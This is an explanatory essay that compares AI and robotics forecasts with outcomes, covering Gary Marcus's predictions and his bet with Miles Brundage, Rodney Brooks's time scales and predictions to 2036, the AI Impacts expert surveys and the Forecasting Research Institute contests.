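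Marcus predicted for 2026 that AGI would not arrive that year or the next, that home humanoids such as Optimus and Figure's robots would be mostly demonstrations with little product, and that work on world models and neuro-symbolic methods would increase. The humanoid prediction has held up well, since the home robots on sale still depend heavily on remote workers. Interest in world models has also grown, with RoboJEPA as one example. Whether the AGI prediction was right depends on how AGI is defined, and there is no agreed definition. No model met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees in November 2026, which favours Marcus, but he did not predict that a model would help prove the Riemann hypothesis that month.

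Marcus's best-known warning, a March 2022 article called *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, gave no date for the wall and no way to measure it. Deep-learning networks have since far outperformed anything available in 2022 on RoboDojo, in mathematics and in games with unknown rules. Marcus can reply that these systems also use tools, search and verifiers, which he has long recommended. Neither side can win the argument because they did not agree in advance how much credit those additions should get.

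A bet he made in December 2024 is much easier to judge. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, bet that by the end of 2027 AI would be able to do at least eight of ten listed tasks. They include learning a new video game within hours, writing more than 10,000 lines of code without bugs, turning published proofs into a form that a computer can check, and making a Nobel-calibre discovery. If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to charity, and if Marcus loses, he gives $2,000. On money alone, Brundage should accept those terms only if he thinks his chance of winning is at least

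$$\frac{20{,}000}{20{,}000 + 2{,}000} \approx 0.91$$

The bet is attractive to Marcus at any lower probability, so it shows that Brundage is very confident but gives very little indication of how confident Marcus is. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 and the 17 million lines of Lean suggest that AI could soon complete the tasks on games and proofs, though neither result meets the bet's exact terms. The outcome of other tasks, such as writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay, will depend on the judges' taste.

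### Brooks's four time scales

In an August 2026 essay, Brooks argues that forecasts go wrong because technologies develop on four time scales and people mistake the speed of one for that of another.

- **Research.** An idea usually takes ten to twenty years to become a solid laboratory demonstration, and sometimes much longer. A "gold rush" then follows, with major improvements to the same idea every six months or so.
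- **Hype.** An obscure idea can reach the daily business press very quickly. In San Francisco, advertisements for AI agents went from none in mid-2025 to most of the AI advertisements on buses a year later.
- **Deployment.** Mass adoption of a well-engineered product typically takes twenty years or more for software, and longer for hardware.
- **Economic change.** Technologies that reshaped the world economy, such as electricity in homes and container shipping, needed more than fifty years of continuous large-scale use.

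Driverless cars show how long deployment can take after a demonstration. Brooks first saw a talk about a self-driving car on a German motorway in 1987, and rode in a forerunner of Waymo's cars in 2012. In 2026 he could take a Waymo home, but Waymos were still a tiny part of San Francisco's traffic. He gives another example in *Deployment at scale takes decades* (2025). In 1985 he and a French group independently worked out how a robot could correct its map when it returned to a place it had already visited. The idea became the basis of simultaneous localisation and mapping, which drones and mobile robots now use, but it took about thirty years to become practical.

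The January 2025 scorecard contains a more exact rule. After a laboratory demonstration, a robot technology needs at least ten years of steady improvement to work 99.9 per cent of the time, and every further ten years adds another nine. If $t$ is the number of years since the demonstration, the lowest failure rate the rule allows is

$$f(t) = 10^{-(2 + t/10)} \quad \text{for } t \ge 10$$

Brooks says that real work requires four to six nines of reliability (99.99 to 99.9999 per cent), and that reaching this would take 20 to 40 years. The rule is valuable because learned policies could soon prove it wrong. In Generalist's tests, the failure rate for folding boxes fell from 19 to 1 per cent between one system and the next. If a company demonstrated a new skill in 2026 and showed by 2030 that customers' robots were performing it with fewer than one failure in 10,000 attempts, the rule would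 be wrong for that skill. The best rate that Generalist reports, one failure in 100, is still 100 times that threshold.

### Chatbots and the reader's question

Chatbots became widely used in less than the twenty years that Brooks allows for software. ChatGPT launched in November 2022, and the bank UBS estimated that it had about 100 million users within two months. OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users in October 2025, less than three years after the launch.

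Brooks could defend his figure for software in two ways. He dates the research behind language models to the first mathematical neurons in 1943, so their sudden success came after decades of work. He also distinguishes adopting a product from trying it, because a business has to reorganise its work to rely on new software. Both points are fair, but 800 million people using a product every week is adoption in the ordinary sense. His figure is too high, at least for software that people can open in a browser.

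A reader of the essay raised a similar objection. The reader noted that the car had taken fifty years to become commonplace, but asked whether the cycles were getting shorter, perhaps to ten years in the age of generative AI. Brooks replied that the reader was making the "this time is different" mistake, and compared the belief to expecting to be alive when Jesus returns. He gave no figures on whether the cycles are getting shorter, which could be true even if people believe it because they wish to live in special times.

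Brooks had given a better answer in 2018, when another reader pointed to the rapid change from early mobile phones to the iPhone X. He replied that phones could spread alongside the existing network, so nobody had to give anything up, whereas driverless cars would compete for a fixed amount of street. This explains the recent cases well. Chatbots ran on phones and computers that people already owned. IPv6, a new internet addressing system defined in 1996, had to replace equipment that still worked, and more than 25 years later the old system still carried over half of all traffic. Electric cars also have to replace existing cars, and they need somewhere to charge.

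Robots belong mostly with the slow cases, because somebody must manufacture, install and maintain each one. But the results with GPT-6 Astra suggest a partial exception. If a general-purpose model can control an arm that a factory already owns, a software update with a better model could improve that arm. Manufacturing time would then still limit the number of robots, but not how quickly each one improves. Forecasts that expect humanoids to enter homes as fast as chatbots spread therefore leave out manufacturing time, while the electric car's slower pace is a
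 poor guide for robots that software updates can improve.

### Brooks's predictions to 2036

In *Five new technology predictions for the next decade* (2025), Brooks makes five predictions for the decade up to 1 January 2036. Two concern quantum computers and new kinds of neural network. The other three concern robots and language models, and all of them need more precise terms before anyone can score them.

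**Self-driving cars.** Brooks predicts that Waymo and Zoox will determine whether self-driving cars succeed in the United States, and that "No one else matters." This would be wrong if a third company, such as Tesla, were running a larger driverless service than either of them by the end of 2035, or if both closed and another company kept driverless taxis going. He adds that the rate of human intervention will determine profitability. This would be wrong if a company made steady profits while people still helped its cars every few miles, but outsiders cannot check while the companies keep the rate secret.

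**Humanoid robots.** He predicts that the dexterity of robots in use will remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036, even if it improves markedly. The prediction can be tested only if "pathetic" is defined, and the definition can be based on the skills he lists as missing: grasping objects that are out of sight, and handling several small objects at once in one hand. The prediction would fail if a robot on general sale could find a key in a full pocket and sort a handful of coins, at half a person's speed and in homes it had not seen before.

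Brooks also predicts that walking humanoids will remain too unsafe to be near people unless they have new types of mechanical systems. A full-size robot with today's stiff, motor-driven legs would refute this if it worked closely with people for years and had a good injury record. Judges would have to agree in advance on what counts as a new type of mechanical system, or Brooks could credit any success to one. They should also specify that the robot must walk on legs, because he expects companies to keep calling wheeled machines "humanoids".

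Brooks expects useful language models to be surrounded by "lots of mechanism to keep them boxed in", and he thinks it is key that they can explain which data led to an answer. He cites the links provided by Google's Gemini as an early sign. But a link to a web page only helps a reader check a statement; it doesn't identify the training data that produced it. If the most trusted models of 2035 cannot trace their answers to training data, that part of the prediction will have failed.

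There is already evidence for and against the part of Brooks's forecast about surrounding mechanisms. Brooks argued in January 2026 that constraining models with such mechanisms improves them, while more training does not necessarily do so. On RoboDojo, replacing GPT-5.5 with Astra in the same harness produced a large gain, which came from the model. Wang and colleagues then almost doubled Astra's success rate by changing only what surrounded it. To refute Brooks by 2036, developers would have to show that a newer model gains almost nothing from such mechanisms.

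## Expert surveys and forecasting contests

Brooks and Musk each chose which events to predict. A survey puts the same questions to hundreds of people, so it can measure both the typical forecast and how much forecasts differ. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran the best-known surveys of machine-learning researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Among the several forecasts that can now be checked, the largest errors concerned advanced mathematics, which AI systems could do decades earlier than the researchers expected. The early dates they gave for household skills such as folding laundry have passed, and no robot clearly matches a person at these tasks.

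### Who answered, and how AI Impacts asked

For the 2016 survey, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues invited 1,634 authors from two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 (21 per cent) replied (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017). The 2022 survey went to authors at the same conferences and had a 17 per cent response rate, according to Alexander's essay comparing the two, *Through a Glass Darkly*. For the 2023 survey, Grace, Stewart and colleagues added four more conferences and journals and offered $50 for taking part. They received 2,778 replies from 18,459 working addresses, or 15 per cent (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024).

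Low response rates can distort a survey if people with strong opinions are more likely to answer. Grace and her colleagues found little sign of this in 2023, although researchers in industry were only 61 per cent as likely to reply as the average invitee. A bigger limitation for robotics is that none of the six conferences and journals specialises in robots, so the forecasts about laundry and Lego came mostly from people who work on AI software.

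AI Impacts asked when each task would become feasible. In 2023 it defined this as the point at which one of the best-resourced laboratories could do the task within a year if it chose to. Half the respondents named the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of success. The other half estimated the chance of success within 10, 20 and 50 years. The researchers then fitted a smooth curve $F_i(t)$ to each person's three answers and averaged the curves:

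$$F(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i(t)$$

The forecast date is the year in which $F$ reaches one half. Other ways of summarising the same answers can give quite different dates. In 2016, 27 people estimated when an AI would write a bestselling novel. Grace and her colleagues put the date at 2049 and Alexander put it at 2046, while *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports on a similar survey from 2019, gives 2059 for the 2016 survey. A shift of a few years between surveys may therefore reflect how the answers were summarised rather than a change in opinion.

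### Laundry, Lego and theorems

The table gives Grace and her colleagues' dates for 2016 and Alexander's for 2022.

| Milestone | 2016 forecast | 2022 forecast | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothes-shop employee | 2022 | 2027 | Robots fold customers' clothes, with remote help |
| Assemble any Lego set without specialised hardware | 2024 | 2027 | Well beyond the precision of the robots in the 2026 trials |
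| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km on two legs | 2028 | 2032 | Neither date has arrived |
| Write simple programs, such as a sorting routine | 2024 | 2025 | Achieved in 2021 |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2026 | 2025 | Achieved in 2023 |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | 2027 | Models solved far harder problems in 2026 |
| Prove theorems fit for top journals | 2059 | 2037 | Largely achieved in 2026 |
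| Beat the best players at the video game Angry Birds | 2019 | 2024 | Not achieved by 2023 |

The theorem milestone is only "largely" achieved because it also required the machine to choose the theorems. In October 2026 OpenAI released 372 results on problems that people had already posed. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63 per cent fully solved the problem and at least three were important enough for a Fields Medal. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, so it produced a publishable result for roughly one in eleven. A strict judge might not call that "routinely" proving theorems, which was the survey's wording.

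Even so, the researchers underestimated how fast AI would progress. djbinder notes in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026) that AI systems, or people with heavy help from them, solved dozens of open problems within a few months that year. A forecast of 2059 was about 33 years too late, and the revised forecast of 2037 was about 11 years too late.

The forecasts for physical tasks were off by less, and they were too early rather than too late. The 2016 survey's date for laundry passed almost five years ago. Weave's robots now fold clothes for paying customers, but a person has to help about 8 per cent of the time, and Weave has not shown that the robots match a shop employee's speed. The 2022 survey's forecast of 2027 could still prove right. Lego looks harder, because the bricks need a much closer fit than the pegs and tubes that many policies failed to handle in simulation.

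### Milestones that break the pattern

Some software milestones took longer than forecast. In 2016 the researchers expected AI to beat Angry Birds within three years, sooner than any other milestone. In 2022 they again expected this milestone to come first, but Alexander found that it was still unmet in 2023. They also predicted too early a date for AI to beat the best StarCraft players using only video of the screen. These errors may be weak evidence about ability, since a laboratory that could beat Angry Birds may have had no reason to try. That explanation is less convincing for laundry, because several companies want to sell a robot that does it.

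Some forecasts were close. The 2016 group expected a machine to play poker well enough to win the World Series by about 2020, and one beat leading professionals in 2019. The 2022 group brought the Putnam date forward by more than 20 years, to 2027, which was roughly right. The running race could become an exception among the physical tasks, because robots don't have to handle objects and can learn to walk and run in simulation. It depends instead on their legs, motors and batteries.

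As of 2023, the 2016 forecasts showed no clear overall bias toward early or late dates. Alexander judged that six milestones had come earlier than expected and six later. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gives the group a Brier score of 0.21, slightly better than the 0.25 it would have earned by giving every milestone a 50% chance. Shifting every forecast later by a factor of 1.5 would have worsened the score to 0.26, and shifting them all earlier by the same factor would have worsened it to 0.29. The researchers were about right on average, but their errors on different kinds of task partly cancelled out.

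The 2022 group looks much worse in Alexander's comparison, which overstates its bias. He found nine milestones reached early and none late, but he was writing in 2023, before any of the group's dates had arrived, so no forecast could yet have been late. Even so, eight of the nine fell outside the range that the researchers had considered 90 per cent certain. Three had happened before the survey began, including the poker win, which the group expected in 2027. ChatGPT reached five more about three months after the survey closed, although the researchers had expected them to take between four and ten years.

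Alexander suspects that many respondents pick a number of years that sounds reasonable instead of working out a date. They might say "about five years" for a fairly hard problem whether asked in 2016 or 2022. The forecast dates would have moved six years later between the two surveys if everyone answered this way, and would not have moved if nobody did and nothing new had been learned. The median shift was three years, but the dates for two physical tasks moved further, laundry by 5.5 years and the running race by six, so those tasks seemed almost as far away as before.

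### Wiring a house or solving a famous problem

Respondents to the 2023 survey expected a robot to be able to install the electrical wiring in a new home by 2040. They expected AI to produce publishable mathematical theorems by 2045 and to solve a long-standing unsolved problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, by 2050.

Mathematics came first, with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem, only three years after the survey. The proof does not strictly meet the survey's terms, because Alpöge guided Claude's search and the survey allowed no human input beyond the list of problems. OpenAI's single-prompt results from October come closer, since one AI agent produced almost all of them, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026).

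House wiring remains much further off. In April 2026, Denain and Rivière still had to ask readers of *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* to "suppose" that robots could perform most manual tasks. The 2040 date may prove accurate, or even too late, but respondents got the order wrong. They may have judged proving a famous conjecture to be harder than wiring a house because very few people can do the first and hundreds of thousands can do the second, which is the mistake Moravec's paradox warns against.

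### Every task or every occupation

AI Impacts also asked some respondents when unaided machines would be able to do "every task" better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others when the same would be true of every occupation. The table shows the date by which each group thought there was a 50% chance of this happening.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
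| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The forecast date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, yet in every survey it was at least 69 years later.

Grace and her colleagues do not know why the questions about tasks and occupations drew different answers, but they suggest several explanations. The question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption, while the one about occupations did not. Respondents also considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers before they answered the question about all occupations, and these concrete examples may have made full automation seem harder. Some may have thought about when employers would adopt the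 machines, despite instructions not to.

Another possible explanation, which matters more for robotics, is that the word "occupation" reminded people of physical work and "task" did not. In that case, 2047 would mainly be a forecast about mental work. But responses to another question in the same survey count against this. When asked to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, respondents most often named jobs in computing and mathematics (91 answers), followed by the sciences (77). If physical work had been their main reason for a late date, more of them should have named manual trades. However, they had just answered a question about AI researchers, which may have made them think of computing jobs.

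The forecasts also depended heavily on the form of the answer. In 2023, respondents who named a year for a given probability expected machines to do every task in 17 years, while those who gave a probability for a given year expected it to take 34. The widely quoted date of 2047 gives both versions equal weight, so it depends partly on that choice.

### A contest between experts and skilled forecasters

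AI researchers are not necessarily good at forecasting. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for 169 people. Some were experts in fields such as AI and climate, and others were "superforecasters", people who had predicted world events unusually well. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions whose answers are now known.

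Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress. An AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance of this happening so early, and experts 8.6 per cent. Across this question and three on language-model benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and experts 24.6 per cent.

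Both groups also overestimated progress in climate technology. The median expert expected machines to capture 600,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected 320,000. The actual figure was about 10,000. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, compared with forecasts of $3.50 and $4.50.

The tournament asked different people different questions from those in the AI Impacts surveys, but its results fit the same pattern. They are limited evidence about robots, because carbon capture and hydrogen depend on subsidies and energy prices as well as engineering, and two technologies cannot represent all machines. The results do suggest that forecasters can underestimate how long it takes to build and pay for equipment, even when the technology already works.

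Individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities. The median forecast was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not beat extending the trend. A company planning for household robots could therefore base its forecasts on measured trends in cost and failure rate, then use expert opinion to adjust them.

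### What disagreement can reveal

The institute has since set up a panel that answers new questions regularly. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, report that the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came about a year later. A 60 per cent forecast is not wrong because the event happened, but the timing is informative. If the chance had been the same in each of the 15 years, the experts' forecast would imply a chance in the first year of

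$$1 - 0.4^{1/15} \approx 0.06$$

Probably few experts thought the risk was constant, and many would have expected it to rise as models improved. That would make the implied chance for the first year even smaller.

Murphy and colleagues also divided the variation in the panel's forecasts into two parts:

$$\text{total variation} = \text{each expert's own uncertainty} + \text{disagreement between experts}$$

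Disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the uncertainty, so much of it would remain even if they all came to agree. Forecasts can also differ between groups of experts for reasons that have little to do with evidence. In the 2016 survey, respondents who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected machines to do every task in 30 years, while those who had studied in North America expected it in 74. Surveys are good at revealing such differences but cannot show which group is right.

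The wording of one question also caused trouble. It asked panel members to predict how the panel would later judge the pace of progress, and the institute at first reported the answers as if they were ordinary probabilities. An answer of 70 per cent could mean either a 70 per cent chance of progress so rapid that everyone would recognise it, or near-certainty that 70 per cent of the panel would call the progress rapid. The institute revised its report after critics pointed out the problem, according to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

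### Forecasts for household robots

There is less evidence about what roboticists expect, and it is older. In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), the computer scientist Toby Walsh surveyed specialists in AI and robotics. The median roboticist saw an even chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2065, and the median AI expert by 2061, so working with robots seems to have made little difference. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) gives a much earlier date, 2039, for the non-experts in Walsh's survey, who had been reading an online article about a poker program. Walsh asked about intelligence in general, so his results don't show when roboticists expected machines to do particular physical tasks, such as cleaning a kitchen.

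Experts surveyed in 2020 and 2021 expected that within ten years machines could take over 47 per cent of the time people spend washing dishes, according to a comment on *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. The commenter found it unclear what automating 47 per cent of a chore would mean. A dishwasher already does the washing, so much of the remaining work is scraping, loading and unloading. It would be better to ask whether a robot could clear a table and fill the dishwasher in an unfamiliar kitchen, how long it could take and how many plates it could break.

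In a more recent forecast, on the forecasting website Metaculus' question *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot*, 112 forecasters gave a 74 per cent chance that a robot able to learn new tasks from video would be on sale for under $20,000 before 2030. Their reasons include falling prices for Chinese humanoids and progress in learning from video. But price and the ability to learn are easier to demonstrate than dependable work, so a cheap robot that learned a few simple tasks from video might meet the question's criteria and still need a remote worker to finish the laundry.

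The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* lists robotics among the subjects of recent panel surveys. The panel includes both AI specialists and superforecasters, so its robotics forecasts may eventually provide a better test and could show whether either group has learned from the errors on laundry and mathematics.
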